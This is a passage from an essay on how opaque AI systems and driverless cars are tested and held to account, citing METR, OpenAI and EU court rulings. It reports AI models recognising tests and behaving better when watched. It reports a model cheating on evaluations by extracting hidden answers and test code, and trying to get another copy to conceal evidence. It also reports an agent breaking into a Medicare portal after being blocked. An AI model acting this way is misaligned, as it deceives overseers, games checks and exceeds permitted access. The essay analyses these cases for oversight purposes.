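Examiners can accept such a short test because they know a great deal about the candidate before it starts. They have never seen her encounter a horse, a fallen tree or a child chasing a ball, but they can assume that she knows what these are and doesn't want to hit them. If she handles one roundabout well, she can probably handle another in the rain. These assumptions rely on the uniformity of human minds that Hill describes. Insurers also have records of millions of earlier drivers who passed similar tests, so they know roughly how often people like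 her will crash.

The short test has familiar gaps, too. It cannot show whether she will drive drunk in two years' time, but we know that some people do, so we have breathalysers and penalties.

A new driving system doesn't come with this background knowledge. An examiner who sees it stop for a pedestrian can't assume that it would also stop for one pushing a bicycle or wearing a costume. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a driving test designed for machines, with one part on separate skills and one on overall driving. They applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also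 revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about.

Nobody could have predicted any of this from Waymo's record. Two people who have passed the same driving test have much more in common than two driverless-car programs. A regulator judging a new model therefore has to find substitutes for what a driving examiner already knows about people. The record of an earlier version can help if engineers know what they changed, and so can a much longer test that deliberately includes rare situations. Restricting the system to conditions it has already met leaves less to assume. Knowledge of how it works can also help, for example if engineers can show that it detects any kind of solid object in its path.

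### When the cases change

Even a long test may use the wrong cases. The cases a system meets in use can differ from those it was trained or tested on, which is called distribution shift. Waymo notes that the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide hardly any evidence about driving in snow.

Suppose a driving system makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of ordinary trips and 20% of snowy ones. Tests in Phoenix, where it almost never snows, would show a failure rate of about 0.1%. In a city where 5% of trips are snowy, the rate would be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, eleven times as high. More tests in Phoenix would make the engineers more confident in the 0.1% figure without bringing it any closer to the snowy city's rate.

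The human standard also varies from place to place. According to Awan, drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A system that is safer than the national average could still make Boston more dangerous.

People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, but a driver from Phoenix who sees snow for the first time knows it is slippery and will probably slow down, even if not enough. A network may give a confident answer to a case unlike any it has learned from. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the system out of conditions it wasn't tested in, and Waymo keeps its cars to particular areas. This works for snow, which is easy to anticipate, but it is harder for a bank whose network learned from borrowers in years when hardly anyone lost their job. When a recession begins, the application forms may look much the same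 as before, but fewer applicants will repay, and the bank may not find out for a year or more.

### The same mistake in every copy

A firm can run one model in thousands of places at once, so testing one copy tests them all. But the copies also make the same mistakes. If two doctors each miss 5% of tumours, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same tumour only 0.25% of the time. If a hospital runs a model twice on the same scan to get a second opinion, the second run will usually repeat any mistake in the first. Likewise, if every bank uses the same model, an applicant refused by one may be refused by all of them.

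Shared mistakes can also happen all at once. Imagine 10,000 cars, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one car fails each day, and the engineers soon notice. But if one rare event, such as a new kind of road sign or a corrupted map, makes all the cars fail together, the fleet may run for 27 years without a failure and then have 10,000 in a day. The average rate is the same in both cases, but a test lasting a few months would almost certainly miss the shared failure.

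People also share mistakes. Some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and surgeons all over the world once believed the same false theory about breast cancer. It took decades to change their minds, whereas engineers who find a fault in a model can correct every copy within days. Over a long enough period, this advantage of machines may outweigh the danger of shared mistakes, provided that somebody notices the first failure and its effects can be undone.

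The company may also have to stop the whole fleet until it has found the fault. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. Nobody takes all human drivers off the road after one of them does something terrible, because one driver's fault is little evidence about the rest.

Each repair also changes the system slightly, so strictly speaking the old record no longer applies. Waymo combines the miles of many software releases in its statistics because each release has too few miles by itself. If a release drives 20 million miles without a death before the next one replaces it, its record shows only that it causes no more than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Using the combined record for the newest release is reasonable if the changes were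 small, but somebody has to examine the changes to know that.

### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of how people test AI and because invented test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

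If a model can tell when it is being tested, a clean test record can be almost worthless. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 3,000 tests, it fails to recognise 150, so the chance that it behaves well in all 3,000 is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. If it does, the testers would report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

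In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported training OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users or secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they might be in a test. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more often when the researchers made them less aware. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

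The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It observed the model reasoning substantially about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI could presumably detect worse tendencies too. It said it could become more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it "impossible" to rule this out with traditional tests before release, and says that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

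People also behave differently when someone is watching. Learners check their mirrors conspicuously during a driving test, and drivers brake for speed cameras and then accelerate again. Employers deal with this by using surprise inspections and customer complaints. AI testers have some better methods. They can build tests from real cases, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and run the same case a thousand times on a model that doesn't remember the previous attempts. If the model writes a chain of thought, they can read it, although it may leave out what influenced the model. They may also be able to find the internal pattern that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

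Driving examiners have a good idea of what a person might do once they stop watching, such as speeding or using a phone. Nobody has a comparable list for a new model. So evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for AI than for people, at least for systems that read or see enough to detect that they are being tested. A neural network that assesses loan applications from twenty numbers can't recognise a test, because a test file looks the same as a real one.

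### A score between 11 and 270 hours

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that testers sometimes can't interpret a score without knowing how the model got it. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score.

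| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It had few long tasks to begin with, and leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

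The right figure depends partly on what people want to know. Someone who wants to use the model for programming should count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is useless. Someone who worries about what the model could do if it ignored the rules learns more by counting cheating as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some cheating may result from unclear rules.

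The testers discovered the cheating by looking closely at what the model had done in each task, without needing a theory of the network's weights. A teacher does the same by asking to see the working when a weak student suddenly gets 95%. But METR could count only the cheating it detected, so a model that cheated more skilfully would have got a higher score and raised fewer doubts. METR's confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

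### When results are enough

Test results alone are enough to judge the reliability of a program that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. It makes mistakes often enough for engineers to count them, each one does little harm, and the post office soon finds out about them. The handwriting on next month's letters will look much like this month's, and the program can't detect when it is being tested. An old, unchanged loan network comes close to meeting these conditions for predicting repayment while the economy is stable. An explanation might still be useful to people who are refused loans, but the bank can find out how reliable the network is without one.

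Inspection becomes more valuable when serious failures are too rare to count. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's email about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, objects that they considered only a car's accident-free miles. It argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and that the confidence a clean record justifies depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

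For example, suppose a system fails either once in 1,000 cases or once in 100,000, and engineers who know nothing else about it consider both rates equally likely. After 1,000 trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a 27% chance that the system has the higher failure rate. If a sound inspection of the design had lowered that chance from 50% to 10% before the trials, the same results would lower it to 4%. Without the inspection, the engineers would need about 3,200 trials without a failure to reach 4%.

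The inspection has to justify that confidence, however. If the engineers are 90% sure only because the design looks sensible to them, they may stop testing too early. Finding nothing alarming inside a network is also weak evidence when most of what happens there remains unexplained. The post office can skip inspecting a postcode reader and count its mistakes instead. But if a system could cause a disaster the first time it fails, its developers can't wait to count mistakes, so they need some other reason to expect it to work. If they have none, they can limit what it is allowed to do.

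## Who answers for an unexplained decision

Even a well-tested system makes mistakes, and the people harmed want somebody to answer for them. If a loan officer unfairly refuses the woman a loan, she can complain about him, and his managers can question him even though he can't trace his own thinking. If a neural network refuses her, she may not know whom to complain about. This worries some people who accept everything Hinton says about how little we know of our own minds.

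### What it takes to hold someone to account

In an influential 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or anyone else entitled to demand answers. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

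Suppose the woman takes her complaint to an ombudsman, an official who investigates disputes between banks and their customers.

| | The bank officer | The neural network | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining and justifying the refusal | He can do both, though his explanation may be inaccurate. | It can do neither. A language model could write reasons, but they may not be the real ones. | Its staff can do both, as far as they understand the network and have kept records. |
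| Answering questions | He can respond, and the ombudsman can look for contradictions. | Engineers can rerun it with changed inputs. | Its staff can respond and run the tests that the ombudsman asks for. |
| Facing consequences | He can lose his bonus or his job. | Engineers can retrain it or switch it off. | It can lose money, customers or its licence. |

The officer can meet all three conditions even though much of his thinking is opaque. We don't expect people to understand their own brains before we blame them. A driver who hits a cyclist can't escape blame by saying, truthfully, that he doesn't know why he didn't see her.

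Penalties don't work on the network, even though engineers can correct it more thoroughly than any manager can correct an officer. If the only purpose of a penalty were to stop a mistake from happening again, retraining might be better. But penalties also make people careful beforehand. An officer who could lose his job over an unfair refusal has a reason to read the next file twice, while the network calculates the next score the same way whatever the bank plans to do with it. Retraining also doesn't make people who were wrongly refused a loan feel that justice has been done.

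Critics are right that a person with an opaque mind can be questioned, blamed and punished, and that a model can't, at least not in the same sense. However, this has little to do with opacity. A bank's points sheet is completely transparent, and blaming it would be just as silly. Whether the model is a neural network or one that anyone can read, a person or an organisation has to answer to the ombudsman for its decisions. Opacity matters if it leaves them with nothing useful to say or makes it unfair to blame them.

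### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it can indeed be unfair to blame them. He thought that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody is in this position. If a crane collapses because of a bad design, its manufacturer is responsible, and if it collapses because the operator ignored the manual, the operator is.
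3. A machine that learns develops its own rules from data and may change them while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things that such machines do.

The usual reply is that whoever deploys the machine answers for it, as with other tools. A dog owner can't predict everything her dog will do, but if it bites the postman she still has to answer for it, because she chose to keep a dog and could have shut the gate. Similarly, a bank that uses a network it can't predict has chosen to take that risk with other people's applications.

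This reply shows that premise 1 is too strong if "responsible" means having to answer for the harm and put it right, though the premise is more plausible if it means deserving blame. Suppose a bank tests its network for bias by race, sex and age and checks the results every month, but the network still marks down people with dyslexia, which nobody had thought to check for. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for this, but the bank can still explain what it did, reverse the refusals and compensate the applicants. We accept similar outcomes when no machine is involved, as when a patient dies although the surgeon did everything properly.

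A more practical gap in responsibility can arise when several firms are involved. One company trains the network, another sells it as part of a package, and the bank sets the cut-off. When the woman asks why she was refused, the bank tells her it didn't design the network. The seller says the method is a trade secret and the bank chose the cut-off. All of this may be true, but she still doesn't know why she was refused. Somebody has to decide in advance which firm will answer to applicants, and that firm then has a reason to demand the records it needs from its suppliers.

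At a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, the American senator Josh Hawley gave a blunt version of the usual reply: "if you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This rule would give developers a good reason to be careful. But payment is only one of Bovens' three elements, and a firm can pay without explaining what happened. The rule also works best for damage that has a price. A hacked company can add up its repair bills, but it is hard to put a figure on an unfair loan refusal if the applicant got a similar loan elsewhere a month later.

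### OpenAI before an Australian committee

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an incident in June 2026, when the company was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that the system kept blocking the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI said it had found no evidence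 that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old training runs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company waited until 10 September to report it, and then used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

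On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He could explain what task OpenAI had set, what the model had done, and which safeguards had been missed. He said the company had been slow to report the breach because staff wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When the committee asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He accepted that both decisions were mistakes.

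None of these answers required him to understand the model's weights. The committee could criticise OpenAI for running a model without its usual safeguards, taking about two months to notice the breach and reporting it late, all of which were people's decisions or failures. This supports the view that the deployer can answer for an opaque system.

It is harder to explain why the model tried to get around the blocks. OpenAI said in its statement that the model was still looking for the original information. This explanation takes the intentional stance, which accounts for behavior by what the model wanted. It makes sense of the steps the model took, but most research assistants who wanted the same figure would have reported that they couldn't get it. OpenAI has also said repeatedly that it did not intend the breach, but this is not evidence about the model's aims.

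OpenAI might find out more by experiment. Engineers could give copies of the model the same task in a replica of the portal, change the instructions or the training, and count how often the copies break in. If a copy trained to report failure gave up at the first refusal, the engineers would learn something about the cause that nobody could learn by questioning a human burglar. They still wouldn't have a full account of the model's reasoning, but a parliament doesn't need one to decide whether the company should run such models again.

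Kwon also couldn't say how many similar incidents there had been. He told the committee that OpenAI had found no others involving Australian websites beyond those already public, but that it was still looking. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. The company was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. Few human wrongdoers would leave investigators such records, but OpenAI was relying partly on its own AI models to search them, and those models are as much a black box as the agents under investigation.

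The committee's biggest problem was that it depended on OpenAI for the facts. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't sent its email. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have discovered more in the meantime or used the word differently. A forum with its own copy of the records could have checked what the model accessed.

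HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Albanese called the hack minor, which may be fair. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider making firms report AI incidents within a set time. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no rule or start date. According to HeadTopics, officials were also to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Such an offence would avoid much of Matthias's problem, because a prosecutor would have to show that the firm took too few precautions, not that anyone foresaw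 what the model would do.

This case was also easy in one respect, because OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the test itself. If a bank had rented the model to research its customers, the committee would have had to question two firms, each knowing only part of what had happened.

### Comparing a machine with an institution

Hinton compared a neural network with a single radiologist. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that AI should instead be compared with the institutions in which people make decisions. He accepts that individual people are fallible and may not know their own reasons, but people who make important decisions seldom act alone. A judge hears both sides, applies published law and gives written reasons, and another court can overturn the judgment. These procedures make up for some of the limits of the judge's mind, and Maclure thinks nothing comparable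 exists for opaque AI.

An appeal court can check whether a judge's stated reasons justify a sentence, even if it doesn't know what really led the judge to impose it. If the reasons don't justify the sentence, the court can change it. Otherwise, the defendant has at least received a sentence that other people have examined and found acceptable.

Maclure draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which says roughly that people who exercise power over others must justify it with reasons that citizens with different beliefs could accept. He concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. So he too wants the organisation that deploys a system to answer for the system's decisions, but he thinks it can do this properly only if somebody can explain them.

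This is a serious objection to the way Hinton set up the comparison, but less clearly one to using opaque systems, because an institution can supervise a machine too. The philosopher Michael Da Silva makes this point in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, where he describes what a medical AI tool typically has to go through before a doctor uses it in countries such as Britain, Canada or the United States. Ethics boards review the trials, and a regulator may then examine whether the tool is safe and effective. In Canada, a province may commission further studies before paying for it. Finally, the doctor has to follow professional guidelines when using the tool and can be sued for negligence. Not every tool goes through every stage, and Da Silva admits that critics often find the standards too low. But he thinks the remedy is to raise the standards, since these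 institutions can judge a tool without anyone explaining how it reaches its results.

Da Silva finds two possible demands in Maclure's argument. If the demand is to know how the system reached its decision, the argument faces the same difficulties as other demands for explanation, including the possible loss of accuracy and the unreliability of post-hoc explanations. The other possible demand is to know why an authority allowed doctors to use the system at all. A regulator can answer this by publishing trial results, as it does for drugs, whether or not the system is opaque. Da Silva's conclusion applies only to some rigorously tested medical AI, at least the lower-risk kind.

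The argument that trial results can justify using an opaque system is convincing for diagnosis. If the system finds more tumours than doctors do in trials, that is a good reason to use it on every patient, and few patients need a separate justification for their own scan. The argument is weaker for a refused loan or a prison sentence, where the person affected wants to argue about her own case. A regulator's approval may justify the bank's use of the network, but she can't learn from it what to dispute.

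Suppose the bank's network refuses 1,000 applicants and 40 appeal. If the appeal staff see only each file and its score, they can correct errors in the file, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but they can't tell whether the network gave missed payments too much weight. If they decide each case afresh under a published policy, they can give reasons that the applicants can challenge. The bank then has something like Maclure's institution, but only for people who appeal. If the staff nearly always defer to the score, applicants get little independent review.

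Institutions without machines can also fail in this way. A committee may copy the same paragraph into every refusal, and an appeal may take so long that the applicant gives up. It is therefore more useful to compare an institution as it works now with the same institution after it adopts a network. Comparing the network with an ideal court would be as misleading as the earlier comparison with a lone radiologist. A bank may treat people better after adding a network if it keeps a real appeal, but it may treat them worse if it sacks its appeal staff because the network is more accurate.

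### What the bank owes the woman

Maclure's argument is mainly about when an institution may use its power. Other philosophers begin with the person subject to that power. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a moral right to explanation, distinct from the statutory rights some legislatures have created. Da Silva quotes her warning that opaque algorithms "threaten to undermine the legitimacy and fairness" of the institutions that use them.

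Vredenburgh's argument rests on people's interest in being able to stand up for themselves. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and afterwards how an institution applied them so that they can object to mistakes. She thinks this requires knowing which rules led to the decision and why those rules are supposed to be good ones. The nurse whose insurer charges her more for driving at night needs both kinds of information. She can't judge whether the charge is fair from a list of factors, or work out what to change from a general defence of pricing by risk.

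This right requires the institution to give the rules it really used. It doesn't require anyone to list a network's weights or describe an insurance clerk's neurons, so the objection from Zerilli and colleagues that people never explain themselves at that level doesn't apply. But a network may not follow any rule short enough to tell the nurse, in which case the insurer can't give her what Vredenburgh thinks she is entitled to.

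David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl proposed a different duty in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration. This duty covers both what decision-makers should find out and think about and what they should base the decision on. A bank officer who doesn't read the woman's file has wronged her even if he happens to reach the right answer, and so has one who reads it carefully and then refuses her because of her accent.

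An opaque network makes this duty harder to fulfil. The officer who passes on a score of 0.41 without knowing what produced it can't tell whether it reflects the applicant's missed payments or something that should not count, such as a pregnancy the network inferred from her shopping. He may have good evidence that the scores are accurate on average. But he hasn't considered the reasons for and against lending to *her*, and perhaps nobody else has either.

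The same duty applies to an officer who decides without a machine. His brain may be as opaque as the network, but he can weigh the missed payments against her eleven years in the job without knowing how his neurons do it. Considering someone's case means attending to the reasons that bear on it, and an officer who makes snap judgements fails to do this, as does one who accepts a score blindly. On this view, critics can object more often to opaque AI than to people without applying a double standard, because they ask the same of both.

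Hinton's supporters could reply that the officer may only believe he decided for those reasons. That's a fair reply, because the experiments on self-knowledge suggest that people often fail in this duty without noticing. But they still have the duty, even if they often fail in it. It might also be easier to fulfil before the decision than during it. If a bank's staff spend months discussing which facts should count and then write a points sheet, they have considered the reasons for everyone the sheet applies to, even though nobody spends a minute on the woman's file. They can partly do the same for a network by choosing its inputs and testing what affects its scores.

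Suppose the officer considers every file carefully and wrongly refuses 80 good borrowers in 1,000, while the network wrongly refuses 50. With the network, 30 more people get loans they deserve, and some of them would happily do without anyone's consideration. The duty to consider each applicant is a reason against opaque systems, but it has to be weighed against the interests of people whom a less accurate officer would have refused.

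### When the officer is sincere but wrong

Suppose the officer refuses the woman because of her accent, but sincerely tells her that her income was too low. He hasn't lied, but he hasn't given her the explanation that Vredenburgh thinks she is owed. If she finds a job that pays £5,000 more and applies again, he may refuse her again and give another reason that he also believes. She can use his stated reason to plan only if he treats it as a rule for later cases, as Peters hopes people will.

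She might still be able to use the false reason to object. If the bank's published policy would accept someone with her income, she can cite it and win an appeal without learning about the accent. A false reason can help her as long as it is specific and somebody else has the power to check it against a rule.

The officer also failed to give her due consideration, because he based his decision on something that should not have counted. He would be surprised and perhaps upset to hear this. We might blame him less than an officer who did it knowingly, but she has still lost the loan.

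Someone can give an inaccurate reason for a decision and still have met the duty of consideration. The employer who chose the last of four equally good candidates didn't realise that the order of the interviews had decided his choice. He still met the duty if he listened to everyone and compared them on their merits, since any choice would have been acceptable. But if the first candidate has a right to know why she lost, he hasn't satisfied that right.

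These cases weaken the idea that people automatically give each other something that machines can't. A person's sincere reason may satisfy neither duty. A bank that reruns its network with one fact changed can at least tell the applicant truthfully which changes would have altered the result. The bank would still have to justify relying on those facts, and it would need staff who had thought about whether using them was fair.

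### Can scientists vouch for an opaque instrument?

Scientists face a similar problem when they use opaque AI to produce results that other people will rely on. Inkeri Koskinen and Uwe Peters debated it in a series of articles in 2024. In the last of them, Peters quotes Koskinen's argument that scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't fully check, and that this trust is rational only if somebody can explain, on request, how a study classified its data and what the criteria were for individual cases. Nobody can do this if an opaque program classified the data, so Koskinen concludes that the researcher who used it can't take informed responsibility for the choices made inside it, including those that involve values.

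Peters replies that this standard would rule out trust in people as well. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques in one region and say that she trained on thousands of scans and has been highly accurate so far, but she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her. He argues that if her reasons are good enough, we can get the same sort of reasons from a program that highlights part of an image, together with details of its training and accuracy.

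Koskinen objects that tools for analyzing a program after the fact don't let researchers check whether its classifications are morally and socially acceptable. Peters answers that these tools can show whether race or gender affected a result. Developers can also test the tools, for example by hiding the features a tool highlights and seeing whether the program becomes less accurate. He admits that no single method is foolproof and proposes using several together. Agreement between them is somewhat reassuring, but similar methods can miss the same problem.

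The radiologist's colleagues can check the plaques without trusting her account of her own thinking, and they can also check a plaque that a program highlights. If the program highlights a part of the scan that looks ordinary to everyone, they know which area it flagged but not whether that area shows a sign of disease.

Peters also accused Koskinen of giving developers an excuse to deny responsibility for any system that is opaque enough. She answered that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for building a tool for which they can't take informed *epistemic* responsibility, meaning that they can't vouch for its results. Peters thinks this still lets them deny responsibility for the system's reliability. He holds them responsible for that too, because they choose the training data, test the system and correct it.

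Koskinen's distinction is useful. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Medicare breach, but its apology gave nobody a reason to trust that model's next answer. A scientist who takes the blame for a faulty instrument doesn't make its readings more accurate either. But Peters is right that people can do a lot to find out how far to trust an instrument they don't understand. He also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, which seems to fit scientific practice better than Koskinen's requirement of a guarantee.

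Suppose researchers use an opaque program to sort 100,000 online posts into threatening and harmless ones. Two people independently classify a random 1,000 of them and settle their differences. The program disagrees with their final labels on 30. If the program finds threats in 10% of posts from one year and 25% from the next, errors of about 3% can't explain the rise, and the researchers can stand behind that result. They couldn't if the figures were 10% and 11%. And if all 30 errors were in the sample's 100 posts in a minority dialect, the program would be wrong about 30% of those, so the researchers shouldn't use it to draw conclusions about their authors.

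## What the law demands of human and automated decisions

In the United States, the woman has the same legal right to the bank's reasons whether an officer or a network refused her. In the European Union, she has some rights against automated decisions that she doesn't have against human ones. Legal duties to explain also vary among human decision-makers, since judges usually have to give reasons for their decisions and juries often don't.

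### Why judges give reasons and juries need not

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights explained why judges give reasons for their decisions. Reasons show the parties that the judge has heard them, which makes them more willing to accept the result. Giving reasons also obliges judges to rely on objective arguments, and it protects the rights of the defence. Judges needn't answer every argument in detail, but they must address the essential issues. Many officials have a similar duty. For example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own authorities to give reasons for their decisions.

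Jurors in Britain and Ireland deliberate in private and announce a verdict without explaining it, so the jury is a black box to the defendant. The Irish government told the court that this secrecy and the lack of reasons belong together, and that requiring jurors to explain themselves would change the nature of jury trial.

Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège with seven others for the 1991 murder of André Cools, a Belgian politician, and the attempted murder of Cools's partner. An anonymous informer, whom no judge ever questioned, had told the police that Taxquet helped plan the killing. After a trial of more than two months, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury, including four on whether Taxquet was guilty of the murder and the attempted murder and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

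The European court held that jurors don't have to give reasons, but that the defendant and the public must still be able to understand the verdict. It named three safeguards that can make up for the missing reasons:

- The judge can give the jury directions on the law and the evidence. In Britain the judge sums up the evidence and sets out the steps of reasoning that lead to a verdict.
- The judge can ask precise questions. At the French trial of Maurice Papon, the jury answered 768 of them, so the answers themselves showed what it had decided.
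- The defendant may be able to appeal.

Taxquet had too little of any of these. The indictment didn't specify which evidence the prosecution could use against him. The questions put to the jury were the same for every defendant and mentioned no particular facts. He could appeal only on points of law. He couldn't tell what part the jury thought he had played, and the European court couldn't tell whether the jury had relied on the informer. The court ruled that the trial was unfair.

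Belgium has since changed its law so that juries explain their convictions, according to The Brussels Times' *3 sentences for Belgium after failing to motivate verdicts*. An article whose abstract appeared on ECHR Blog (2011) found remarks in the Taxquet judgment that might threaten juries in common law countries too. But the European Court of Human Rights has not gone that far. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the case of a woman tried for murdering her five children, it decided that the safeguards were adequate. The dissenting judges thought the jury should have given reasons for finding her guilty and criminally responsible.

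A bank could copy some of these safeguards without looking inside its network. It could tell applicants which facts the network receives and what it predicts, and have staff decide appeals afresh. But the jury is a weak precedent for leaving loan decisions to an opaque system. Countries keep juries partly because they want citizens to take part in justice, a reason that doesn't apply to a bank's network. Jurors also decide only after a public trial in which the defence can answer every piece of evidence. A loan applicant usually learns what counted against her only after the refusal, if at all.

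### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

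In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under this judgment a score itself counts as an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for a bank to avoid these rules by buying a score from another company and having an officer sign the refusal, because an officer who merely passes on a score doesn't turn it into a human decision.

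The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what "meaningful information" includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she hadn't received enough information. But when she asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing new.

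An expert appointed by another Austrian court listed what she should receive, including her data, the formula, the value given to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation", but it didn't adopt the list. The agency must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The complexity of the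 system doesn't excuse the agency from explaining. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The court describes this as a right to an explanation of how the "mechanism" works, but the explanation doesn't have to include every calculation. The court suggests a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the woman that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

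The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. A plausible letter that names missed payments isn't enough if the network would have refused her even without them. CK's case shows why faithfulness is needed, since what the agency told CK didn't match the result. The court said the agency would have to explain that difference.

The Court of Justice also ruled on trade secrets. A firm that wants to keep something secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An independent expert might therefore examine a formula that the applicant never sees. This procedure deals well with secrecy but not with complexity, so an expert given a neural network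 would still have to run tests.

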